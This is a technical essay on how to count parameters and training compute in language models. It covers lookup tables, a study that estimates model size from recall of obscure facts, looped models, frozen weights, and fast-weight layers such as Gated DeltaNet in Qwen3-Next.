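Replacing some experts with a table in DeepSeek's model added 1.9 points on TriviaQA but 5.0 on BBH, which tests reasoning. DeepSeek attributes the gains to the table saving work in the early layers. When an ordinary model processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", it needs about six layers to go from representing a country, to a title, to a particular person. A table can supply much of this at once, which leaves more layers for the rest of the task. Representations in layer 5 of Engram-27B, the model with the table, were most like those in about layer 12 of MoE-27B, the model without it.

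### Bits per parameter

A model's parameters limit how many facts it can hold, however it stores them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) draws on two measurements of that limit. In one, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts, each of which links an entity and an attribute to a value. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew exactly how much information they contained. For example, a value picked at random from 1,024 options takes 10 bits, however the model encodes it. The models could recall about 2 bits of information per parameter.

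Morris and colleagues found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for GPT-style models. To separate memorization from generalization, they trained models on random sequences. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. On ordinary text, models memorized examples until their capacity was full and then began to generalize. The two figures are compatible because the 3.6 bits cover anything a model memorizes, while the 2 bits cover facts it can recall when asked.

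At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could hold 350 billion bits, or 44 gigabytes, of facts, which is an eighth of the space its weights take up. An institution's founding year takes about 9 bits to store if it could be any of 500 years, so it needs four or five parameters. A model with a billion parameters could store at most about 220 million such dates, even if it learned nothing else.

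More training compute can't raise this limit, but it helps a model get closer to it, since a model rarely memorizes a fact it sees only once. Li cites an estimate that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

The ceiling of 2 bits per parameter is also of little use for estimating how many facts a table stores. Kocur's largest 47-million-parameter model has another billion parameters in tables, which at 2 bits each could hold far more facts than the rest of the model. But it scored 16.4 percent on the quiz, about the same as a plain model with 107 million parameters, which scored 16.1 percent.

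### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If facts take up a fixed amount of space, the number of obscure facts a model knows should indicate its size. To test this, Li, who works at Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions whose answers nobody could work out by reasoning, such as when a museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist studies. Li's preprint first appeared in April 2026. Li is its only author and directed an AI coding agent that ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

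The questions fall into seven levels of difficulty, based on which of six models of increasing size answer them correctly. A question goes into the third level, for example, if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion does not. After removing 89 questions with ambiguous names or other faults, Li tested 93 models with published sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. A typical model with 10 billion parameters got about 40 percent right, and one with a trillion got about 72 percent. Size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores.

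The 41 mixture-of-experts models are the most useful part of the test because each has both a total and an active parameter count. Total parameters predicted their scores with an R² of 0.67, and active parameters with an R² of 0.41. This makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts, including those not used for a given token. Training compute depends on active parameters, so the total count has an advantage over compute for predicting these scores.

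But parameter count is the only input to Li's calibration. Larger models usually train with more compute, and the fit alone can't separate the two. Li also dropped any question that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, which favors a link with size. When Li predicted each model's size from a fit to the other 92, the results were almost as good, so the reference models don't explain the whole pattern.

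The estimates for individual models are rough. Li gives a range of about a factor of three in either direction, and some errors were larger. The estimate for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B was 490 billion parameters, and the estimate for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, was 18 billion. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, whose size is secret, the estimate is 5.3 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.7 to 17.1 trillion. That estimate is an extrapolation, because the largest of the 93 models has 1.6 trillion parameters.

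Training a model to admit uncertainty also lowers its score, because "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not smaller models. An earlier version of the preprint subtracted points for wrong answers, and two outside readers showed that the estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the size of this penalty. They also found that the scoring code did not match its description. Li then removed the penalty and replaced single estimates with ranges.

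### The Densing Law

Li's results are also relevant to the Densing Law, the claim that the ability a model can fit into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this is true, a model with 7 billion parameters could soon match an older one with 70 billion, and parameter counts from different years would not be comparable.

Li calculated that if the law held for factual questions, a new model should score as well as one twice its size released 3.5 months earlier. Doubling the size adds about 4.5 points in this dataset, so scores at a fixed size should rise by about 1.3 points a month. The actual rise across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 was 0.13 points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

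Li then fitted the same kind of trend to published scores on other tests. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, and GPQA Diamond asks science questions that need reasoning:

| Test | Models | R² with size alone | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
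| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

This is better described as a limit on where the Densing Law applies than as a falsification of it, as Li calls it. Models of a given size have quickly improved at reasoning, as the law predicts, but have not become noticeably better at recalling obscure facts. A 30-billion-parameter model from 2026 may solve problems that much larger models could not solve in 2023, yet know about as many founding dates as a 30-billion-parameter model from 2023.

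The flat trend is also some evidence that parameters matter more than compute for recall. Developers have been training small models on more and more text per parameter, so if compute limited recall, newer models should recall more facts than older ones of the same size. But newer models decline to answer more often, and Li's scoring gives no credit for those questions, so recall could have improved somewhat despite the flat trend.

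## Weights used repeatedly and weights never trained

Mixtures of experts and lookup tables add parameters with little extra compute. By contrast, a looped model sends each token through the same block of layers several times, so every pass increases compute per token without adding parameters.

### Counting a looped model

Let $N_{\text{loop}}$ be the number of parameters in the repeated block and *R* the number of passes. The model does as much arithmetic per token as a plain model with

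$$N_{\text{unroll}} = N + (R-1)\,N_{\text{loop}}$$

parameters. This is the unrolled count, the size the model would have if every pass had its own copy of the block. Training takes about 6 FLOP per unrolled parameter for each token. *Byte Language Models* (2026) states the usual convention: *N* counts each shared parameter once, and compute includes every pass.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model that stores 3.5 billion parameters: 1.5 billion in parts that run once, 1.5 billion in a looped block of four layers, and 0.5 billion in the embedding table. In training, the block ran about 32 times on average, which gave the model an effective depth of 132 layers. Counting the block's parameters each time it runs gives an unrolled count of 3.5 + 31 × 1.5 = 50 billion. With 800 billion training tokens, 6*ND* gives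 1.7 × 10²² FLOP for the stored count and 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the unrolled count.

The true figure lies between the two because the team, to save memory, backpropagated through only the last eight passes of the block. The other 24 used 2 FLOP per parameter instead of 6, which brings the total to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Huginn has a fiftieth of GPT-3's parameters but was trained with two fifths of the compute.

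Looping increases some memory use, because a transformer keeps intermediate results for the text it has already read, and each pass produces its own set. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, calculated the effect for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 20 layers. Running the middle 16 layers eight times multiplies the arithmetic per token by 6.4. An 80-gigabyte processor can then hold 16 texts of about 4,000 tokens at once, down from 105.

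### From Universal Transformers to recurrent depth

Reusing weights across layers is nearly as old an idea as the transformer. The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied one layer repeatedly, and *ALBERT* (2019) reports that this model beat the standard transformer at language modeling and subject-verb agreement. The ALBERT model was a version of Google's language model BERT in which all the layers shared one set of weights. *Comparative study on Judgment Text Classification for Transformer Based Models* (2023) gives ALBERT 12 million parameters and BERT 110 million, and concludes that ALBERT needs less computation because it has fewer parameters.

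Weight sharing reduces storage but not computation, as *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) points out. A layer with a width of 768 has about 7 million weights, and running it twelve times takes as many multiplications as running twelve separate layers with 85 million weights in total.

The models of 2025 were much larger. Huginn did better on reasoning tests when it ran more passes, and it kept improving over more passes on school mathematics than on easier questions. A user can therefore use more compute on a hard question, as other models do by writing out longer reasoning. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two models named Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Both run their whole stack of layers four times, and they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

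Zhu and colleagues present this as a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency, which holds for storage. But counting the parameters once for each of the four passes gives roughly 5.6 and 10.4 billion, so each Ouro model does more arithmetic per token than the ordinary model it matches. *Closing the Loop* (2026) puts the smaller design's training compute per token at 1.4 times that of a dense model with 3.9 billion parameters.

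Looping also didn't help the models store more knowledge. In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that models held about 2 bits of knowledge per stored parameter with or without looping, though looping improved their ability to combine facts.

### What another pass is worth

Researchers have proposed three formulas for a looped model's effective parameter count, all of which assume that the plain model trains on the same text:

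$$\text{linear:}\quad N_{\text{eff}} = N + (R-1)\,N_{\text{loop}}$$

$$\text{power law:}\quad N_{\text{eff}} = N + (R^{\varphi}-1)\,N_{\text{loop}}$$

$$\text{bounded:}\quad N_{\text{eff}} = N + \kappa_1 N_{\text{loop}}\left(1-e^{-(R-1)/\kappa_2}\right)$$

*Parcae* (2026) uses the linear formula in its law for training. The formula is the same as the unrolled count, so it treats every pass as if it added new parameters. Anyone who ranks looped and plain models by compute makes the same assumption.

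Schwethelm and colleagues introduced the power law. They trained 116 models with up to eight passes and shortened the repeated block as the passes increased, so that every model of a given width did nearly the same arithmetic per token. Their fitted φ was 0.46. A value of 1 would mean that a repeated block is as good as separate ones, and 0 that repetition adds nothing. With four passes, a model storing 410 million parameters performs like a plain model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. At equal compute, the best looped models always had a higher loss than the best plain ones, by 0.03 to 0.06 with two passes and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. In a larger test at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the loss was still 0.061 higher with four passes.

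Under the power law, the gain from each pass shrinks but the total still grows without limit. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, proposed the bounded formula, in which it levels off at κ₁ times the size of the block. Their team at Meta fitted all three formulas to the same dense models and then predicted runs left out of the fit. The table gives the typical error in the predicted loss:

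| Runs left out | Linear | Power law | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 passes (fitted on up to 8) | 0.257 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Largest model, 1 billion parameters | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| Longest training, over 400 billion tokens | 0.088 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

The bounded formula did better in every comparison, though it has one more adjustable constant than the power law. The linear formula's error at 16 passes is about ten times the predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

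In a mixture of experts, the router can send a token to different experts on each pass, so repeated passes use some new weights. In a model with eight times as many experts as each token uses in one pass, eight passes sent a token through about 1.7 times as many different experts per layer as a single pass. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced *N* with the active parameters and multiplied both constants by $m^{-\theta}$, where *m* is the active share, so that the constants grow as *m* shrinks. Their final fit gives κ₁ = 0.368, κ₂ = 1.404 and θ = 0.329.

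From these constants one can work out how many extra copies of the block the repeated passes are worth. The power-law column uses the φ of 0.46 that Schwethelm and colleagues measured:

| Passes | Linear | Power law | Bounded, dense | Bounded, an eighth active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.60 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 15 | 2.58 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

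According to Meta's fit, repeating a dense model's block without limit helps about as much as adding 37 percent more parameters to that block, and four passes provide most of the gain. If this is right, looping cannot make a small dense model match the loss of one several times its size.

The exact limit is much less certain than the flattening. At four passes, the two studies differ by almost a factor of three, and how a model is trained clearly matters. Schwethelm and colleagues raised φ to 0.65 by carrying information between passes along two parallel paths. Skipping part of the backward pass, as Huginn's developers did, lowered φ to 0.38, but it improved the loss at a given compute because the compute saved was used to train on more text. The Meta runs stopped at 16 passes, and Chen and colleagues warn that the ceiling is a property of their formula and not a guarantee about longer loops.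 Still, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) also found diminishing returns at a tiny scale when it applied four stored layers up to twelve times.

Loss isn't everything, however. Meta also trained two mixtures of experts at about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP each. One made five passes during training and saw about 3 trillion tokens, while the other had no loop and saw about 6 trillion:

| | Looped, 5 passes | Not looped |
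|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.3 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Active parameters | 0.3 billion | 0.6 billion |
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.8 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| TriviaQA | 27.0 | 39.8 |
| Average of 14 tests | 46.9 | 50.2 |

From training compute alone, one would correctly expect the two models to be about equal at reasoning, but one would not expect the 13-point gap in trivia. That gap fits the earlier evidence that factual recall depends on stored parameters. The larger model was also trained on twice as much text, though, so parameters may not explain the whole gap. The looped model needs less than half the memory for its weights but about 1.8 times as much compute to run.

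That trade can make sense on a phone or a laptop. For a training budget of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and 3 gigabytes of weights at 4 bits each, Meta's law predicts that two passes work best. With 10 gigabytes, it predicts that more experts and no loop work best. This agrees with the summary in *UpLoop* (2026), which notes that looped models had so far beaten plain ones at equal compute only when they were sparse.

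### Parameters that training never changes

A developer can also raise the parameter count with weights that training never adjusts. In *Is the Number of Trainable Parameters All That Actually Matters?*, Chatelain, Djeghri and colleagues (2021) tried this to "cheat" the scaling laws. They trained small GPT-style models on up to 32 billion tokens of French web text, replacing roughly every other layer with a frozen one that had the same number of weights, all kept at their random starting values. The largest model had 12 trainable layers and 11 frozen ones, or about 151 million trainable weights out of 289 million.

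A frozen weight still requires 4 of the usual 6 FLOP per token, because training skips only the computation of that weight's gradient. With this compute included, the models with frozen layers did clearly worse than ordinary models trained with the same total compute.

The team then redrew the curves without counting the frozen weights' compute, since special hardware might one day make it almost negligible. The models now matched ordinary models with the same number of trainable parameters and no frozen ones, so the extra random weights had given no benefit. LightOn had reason to hope for a different result, because it had developed an optical processor for this kind of random multiplication.

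In another experiment, Chatelain and colleagues replaced dense matrices with FastFood, a fast structured transform. A dense matrix with 1,024 inputs and outputs has about a million weights. FastFood has three trainable lists of 1,024 numbers, which scale the inputs one by one, and two fixed mixing steps made of additions and subtractions. It can still connect every input to every output, so the team hoped it would act like a matrix with a million parameters. A 12-layer model built this way performed like an ordinary 6-layer model with a similar number of trainable weights. A less drastic version, which kept about a quarter of the weights in the feed-forward parts, also performed as its number of trainable weights would predict.

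These results support leaving untrained weights out of *N*. A frozen random layer can be regenerated from a short seed, so it holds little information, and in these experiments it added little to the model. But the results come from a six-page workshop paper with no repeated runs, and its largest ordinary model had only about 300 million weights outside the embeddings. The largest model with frozen layers had no ordinary counterpart with the same number of trainable weights, so exact comparisons are possible only at about 21 and 42 million trainable weights. Chatelain and colleagues also cite an earlier study, *Reservoir Transformers*, in which some frozen layers made training more efficient by a different measure.

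The result for structured layers is weaker still, because Chatelain's team trained them with the same learning rate as most of its ordinary models. *Compute Better Spent* (2024) found that structured layers often do much worse with learning rates chosen for dense layers. With suitable rates, some improved faster with compute than dense layers on certain tasks, including image classification. For language models, *Searching for Efficient Linear Layers over a Continuous Space of Structured Matrices* (2024) found many structures that matched dense layers at equal compute but none that scaled noticeably better.

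Looped models also show that the number of trainable parameters is not all that matters, which is the question in the title of Chatelain's paper. A second pass through the same weights lowers the loss without adding parameters. Compute isn't all that matters either, because the second pass lowers the loss less than the same compute spent on new weights.

In a dense model, training takes about 6 FLOP per stored parameter for each token. The figure was 0.29 for Ling-mini-beta, the sparse model from Ant Group, and about 45 for Huginn. Two models with the same parameter count and the same amount of training text could therefore differ in training compute by a factor of about 150. When designers can choose the amount of compute per parameter, neither parameter count nor training compute can be used as a substitute for the other.

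## Fast weights: weights a network writes while it reads

In every model described so far, the weights stay fixed once training ends. Some networks also have weight matrices that start empty for each new text and change with every token. Training doesn't set these weights and the model's file doesn't store them, but the network multiplies its inputs by them as it does with ordinary weights. Several large language models of 2025 and 2026 have millions of such weights for each conversation, and their published parameter counts don't include them.

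### Slow weights and fast weights

Researchers call a network's trained, fixed weights "slow" and its changing weights "fast." *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) traces the idea to the 1980s, when several theorists criticized neural networks for having fixed weights. In 1981, Christoph von der Malsburg proposed a network in which each effective weight was the product of a slow part and a fast part. In 1987, Hinton and Plaut added the two parts instead, but their fast weights differed from the slow ones only in learning rate, and gradient descent trained both. Neither design could learn how to change its fast weights.

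Jürgen Schmidhuber solved that problem in the early 1990s with two networks, one slow and one fast. The slow network takes each input and computes changes to the fast network's weights. Gradient descent trains only the slow network, which learns what changes to write. Schmidhuber was motivated partly by wanting fewer trained parameters relative to the numbers that change while a network processes a sequence.

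In the simplest version, the slow network consists of three trained matrices. They turn the list of numbers for token *t* into a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*. The value is the information to store, the key is the address to store it under, and the query is an address to look up. The fast network is a single matrix *S*, which starts at zero. The write and the read are

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

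The product $v_t k_t^{\top}$ multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key, so two short lists give a whole matrix of changes. Suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value (2, 5), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (4, 1):

$$S_2=\begin{pmatrix}2\\5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

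Multiplying *S*₂ by the query (1, 0) gives back (2, 5), and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives back (4, 1). A query halfway between the keys, (0.5, 0.5), gives (3, 3), the average of the two values.

The matrix is now full, because at most two two-number keys can be at right angles to each other. A third key has to overlap with at least one of them. If the next token has key (0.6, 0.8) and value (10, 0), the write adds 6 and 8 to the top row, and the query (1, 0) then returns (8, 5) instead of (2, 5). Similarly, a 128 by 128 matrix can store at most 128 entries without interference between them.

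### Why linear attention is the same computation

Ordinary attention has no such matrix. It keeps the key and value of every earlier token and compares each new query with all the keys. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. Without softmax, the scores themselves are the weights, and the sum can be regrouped:

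$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} v_\tau\,(k_\tau^{\top} q_t) = \Big(\sum_{\tau \le t} v_\tau k_\tau^{\top}\Big)\, q_t = S_t q_t$$

The expression in the large brackets is the fast-weight matrix. In the example, the query (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 against each of the first two keys, and half of (2, 5) plus half of (4, 1) is again (3, 3).

In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) applied this to linear transformers, which replace softmax with a function that allows the same regrouping. A linear transformer does the same amount of work for each token however long the text is, and it doesn't need to keep the old keys and values. Schlag et al. also pointed out the capacity limit described above.

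Linear transformers did clearly worse than ordinary ones in practice. Softmax can give nearly all the weight to the one key that matches best, even among thousands, which a plain sum can't do. Irie and Gershman point out that a model that keeps every key and value but has no softmax is no more powerful than one with a single matrix of fixed size.

### Correcting an old entry

Another weakness of the simple rule is that it can only add. *S*₂ already stores a value for the key (1, 0). A new token might have the same key with the value (6, 3), perhaps because the text says that someone moved from one city to another. Adding the new entry makes the first column (8, 8), which matches neither the old value nor the new one. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives this inability to overwrite as the reason plain linear attention loses accuracy.

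Schlag and colleagues replaced the addition with the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

1. The network looks up what the matrix already holds under the new key. Here that is (2, 5).
2. It subtracts this from the new value, which leaves (4, −2).
3. It multiplies the difference by a write strength β, which the slow network computes for each token.
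4. It adds the result to the matrix under the same key.

With β at 1, the first column becomes (6, 3), the new value, and the second column doesn't change. With β at 0.5, the first column becomes (4, 4), halfway between the old value and the new one. Irie and Gershman report that the delta rule consistently beat plain addition in language modeling, computer games, time-series classification and image generation.

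Many designs let the write strength β go up to 2, which makes new computations possible, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Suppose a single fast weight holds 1, and a token arrives with key 1, value 0 and strength 2. The write adds 2 × (0 − 1), so the weight becomes −1. The next such token turns it back to 1, so the weight's sign shows whether the number of these tokens so far is odd or even. According to Irie and Gershman, models whose fast weights can only fade and accumulate fail at this task, though they may have as many parameters and as much training compute as models that succeed.

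Later versions also let old entries fade. Gated DeltaNet, from 2025, multiplies the whole matrix by a factor α between 0 and 1 before each write. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) writes its rule, in different letters, as

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

where *I* is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. With α at 1, this is the delta rule multiplied out. Kimi Delta Attention, designed by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a separate factor for each number in the key, so the network can forget some kinds of information faster than others.

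These refinements improve quality. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02, a little less than the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing from writing, so that each can have its own strength. It averaged 53.1 on a set of common-sense tests, against 52.1 for Gated DeltaNet. When both designs also had attention over the most recent 2,000 or so tokens, the averages were 54.0 and 52.3.

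### Fast weights in released models

Transformers are still much better than fast-weight models at retrieving exact details from long texts. Developers therefore mix the two kinds of layer, usually with three fast-weight layers for each softmax attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen team chose this ratio for Qwen3-Next in 2025, and Alibaba Cloud says the mixture consistently did better than either kind alone.

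In July 2026, Moonshot released a much larger model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, a size that Kimi (2026) calls a first for an open model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from the released configuration that 69 of the 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use softmax attention. An earlier Moonshot model with 48 billion parameters had nearly the same proportions. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps all 69 fast-weight layers, and that GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, also uses Kimi Delta Attention.

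Training these layers token by token would mean storing a copy of every fast matrix after each token for the backward pass. For Qwen3-Next and a text of 4,096 tokens, that would be about 77 billion numbers, or 155 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. To avoid this, developers cut the text into chunks. Within a chunk, they compute the layer in its attention form, which doesn't need *S* after every token, and they update *S* only between chunks. With chunks of 64 tokens, the stored matrices take up 2.4 gigabytes.

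### Counting the fast weights of one model

Qwen3-Next publishes enough detail for an exact count. Qwen lists 80 billion parameters in total, about 3 billion of them active, and 48 layers, of which 36 use Gated DeltaNet. Each of those has 32 value heads, which work in parallel, each with a fast matrix of its own. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives 128 as the length of both keys and values, so each matrix has 128 by 128 numbers. The total is

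$$36 \times 32 \times 128 \times 128 = 18{,}874{,}368$$

Each text the model processes therefore has its own set of about 18.9 million fast weights, which takes 38 megabytes at 2 bytes per weight. If the model serves 1,000 conversations at once, it has 1,000 different sets, all of which come from the same 80 billion stored parameters. Together these sets contain about 18.9 billion fast weights and take 38 gigabytes. Above about 4,200 simultaneous conversations, the fast weights outnumber the parameters.

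For a single conversation, one of these layers has far more slow weights than fast ones. The matrices that compute its queries, keys and values turn 2,048 numbers into 8,192, which takes 16.8 million slow weights. The layer has only 0.52 million fast weights, a ratio of 32 to 1. Schmidhuber wanted to improve this ratio, but it reverses only when many conversations share the same slow weights. Schlag and colleagues reported the two counts separately for one of their early models, which had 89.9 million parameters and a state of 0.13 million numbers.

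Switching to fast weights can raise the parameter count. In the small models of *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), an attention layer's own matrices had 0.88 million parameters, and the Gated DeltaNet layer that replaced them had 1.78 million. The whole model grew from 134.5 to 161 million parameters, although the new layers need no extra memory as the text gets longer.

Ordinary attention stores little at first and then keeps growing. Qwen3-Next's other 12 layers each have two key-value heads with a dimension of 256, so they store 12 × 2 × 2 × 256 = 12,288 numbers for every token. The last column below shows what the model would store if all 48 layers worked this way:

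| Tokens read | Fast weights | Keys and values, 12 layers | Keys and values, 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.9 million | 1.2 million | 4.9 million |
| 1,536 | 18.9 million | 18.9 million | 75 million |
| 32,768 | 18.9 million | 403 million | 1.6 billion |
| 262,144 | 18.9 million | 3.2 billion | 12.9 billion |

The last row is for the longest text the model accepts without special settings, according to Qwen. At that length, the 12 attention layers hold about 170 times as many numbers as the 36 fast-weight layers. The numbers in the attention layers, called keys and values, also come from the text and determine the output, so anyone who counted fast weights as parameters would have to explain why keys and values should not count too.

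### Gradient steps at runtime

The delta rule is also a training algorithm. We can treat *S* as a tiny model that should return the value *v* when given the key *k*, and measure its error by ½‖*v* − *Sk*‖², half the sum of the squared differences. One step of gradient descent on this error, with learning rate β, changes *S* by β(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ. Qwen3-Next has 36 × 32 = 1,152 fast matrices, so during both training and use, it takes 1,152 small gradient steps for every token it reads, after letting the old entries fade a little.

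Once the layer's job is to minimize an error, designers can change the error or the method of minimizing it. Test-time training layers, Titans and MesaNet take this approach. According to Irie and Gershman, these designs specify the error directly and reduce it with an explicit optimizer while the model is running, instead of using a fixed one-step update rule.

The fast network can also have more than one layer. If each head of Qwen3-Next had a two-layer network with 128 inputs, 512 hidden units and 128 outputs instead of its matrix, it would have 131,072 fast weights, eight times as many as now. The whole model would have 151 million for each conversation.

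A different approach changes a whole network's weights at runtime without gradient steps. Nzoyem, Keshtmand and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-Space Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a model called WARP, whose only memory is the weights θ of a small network. Each new input *x* changes them by a linear rule:

$$\theta_t = A\,\theta_{t-1} + B\,(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

Training determines *A* and *B*, and the small network with weights θ produces the output. In one test, the model received the first 300 of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit image and had to predict the rest. Its mean squared error was 0.042, compared with 0.049 for the best of four other designs with nearly the same number of trained parameters, about 1.68 million.

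Controlling fast weights can take many trained parameters. WARP's matrix *A* has one for every pair of fast weights, so 1.68 million parameters can control at most about 1,300 fast weights. The delta rule avoids this because the slow network computes only a key, a value and one or two strengths for each fast-weight matrix, whatever values the matrix already holds. WARP was tested on images, time series and physical systems, so its results don't show whether the design would work for a large language model.

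### Parameters or memory contents?

One reason to call these numbers parameters is that the layer uses them the way it uses its other weights. It multiplies *S* by a query just as it multiplies any other weight matrix by its input, and changing *S* changes the function the layer computes. With suitable fast weights, a model can do a task that it couldn't do before it read the text.

In 2020, Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* applied this idea to GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next token, but it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen took this to imply that attention was serving as fast weights, and that training on varied text had taught the model how to learn.

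GPT-3 uses softmax attention, so it has no matrix *S*, but the reading still makes sense. Put the stored keys into one matrix *K* and the values into another, *V*. The output of attention is then

$$y = V\,\mathrm{softmax}(K^{\top} q)$$

This has the form of a two-layer network. *K*ᵀ is its first weight matrix, *V* is its second, and each token adds one hidden unit. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so each token adds 2 × 96 × 12,288, or about 2.4 million, weights. Over its full context, that adds up to 4.8 billion.

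Von Oswald and colleagues showed mathematically that fast weights can learn. They found slow weights that make a simple linear-attention layer carry out one step of gradient descent. The prompt consists of example inputs *z*, each with its correct answer. The slow weights make *z* the key and the error of an initial linear model on *z* the value. The sum of the products *vk*ᵀ is then the gradient that ordinary training would compute from the same examples, apart from its sign convention. When a new input arrives as the query, the layer returns the initial model's prediction after one step of training. The researchers chose these slow weights by hand, so the result proves that such a layer can learn this way, but not that trained language models do.

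A result from 2025 goes further and treats any context as a change of weights, even in an ordinary transformer. Suppose attention passes the list *a* to the feed-forward part when a token stands alone, and *a* + δ when the same token follows some context. If *W* is the first feed-forward matrix, then

$$W(a+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{a^{\top}a}\right)a$$

The added term is a matrix of rank one, meaning that it is the product of just two lists, like a single write to *S*. A network with this altered matrix would give the same result for the token alone as the original network gives for the token in context. (Part of δ also bypasses the feed-forward part, and a change to the numbers that the layer adds to its output can account for that.)

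The formula is exact, but it is weak evidence that a prompt trains the model. It follows from simple algebra and holds for any δ, useful or not. The change to *W* also depends on *a*, so a different token needs a different change, whereas ordinary training produces one set of weights for all tokens. The *W* stored in the computer's memory does not change.

It would also give strange counts. A single word of context could change all 58 billion weights in GPT-3's *W* matrices (604 million per layer), but the lists that describe these changes contain only about 5.9 million numbers.

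Fast weights are arguably memory contents, because training never sets them and the computer discards them when the conversation ends. Anyone with the stored model and the text can recompute them by running the text through the model once.

The fast weights also can't hold more information about a text than the text itself contains. The documentation lists a default vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits to specify. A text of 262,144 tokens therefore fits in about 0.56 megabytes, while the fast weights take up 38 megabytes. After the first token, each matrix of 16,384 numbers is the outer product of two lists of 128 numbers. It can therefore be described with far fewer numbers than it contains, as can an untrained network generated from a random seed.

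Counting fast weights as parameters would also make a model's size depend on how many people are using it. Qwen3-Next would have 80 billion parameters with one user and about 99 billion with a thousand, even though its file would not change.

Researchers who work on these models mostly distinguish fast weights from trained parameters. Nzoyem and colleagues use "weights" for the numbers in the small network that changes at runtime and "parameters" for the numbers set by training in the larger system. This convention seems better because it treats a fast matrix as a layer of the network without adding its temporary numbers to the count of stored ones. The fast-weight count is still worth publishing separately, because it limits how much of a text the layer can store without mixing items together, and it can't be inferred from *N* or *C*.

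### Which FLOP the training figure includes

Fast weights take arithmetic too. For each token, a Gated DeltaNet layer computed one step at a time does roughly the following for every fast weight:

| Step | FLOP per fast weight |
|---|---|
| Let the old entry fade | 1 |
| Look up the old value under the new key | 2 |
| Write the correction | 2 |
| Answer the query | 2 |

The 18.9 million fast weights take about 132 million FLOP for each token. The 3 billion active parameters take about 6 billion, so the fast weights add about 2 percent to the compute.

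The formula 6*N*ₐ*D* omits this 2 percent even during training, because *N*ₐ counts only stored parameters, including the slow matrices that compute the keys, values and queries. For Qwen3-Next's 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass here too, the fast weights took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP more. A complete count of operations would include them, though the chunked method changes the exact number.

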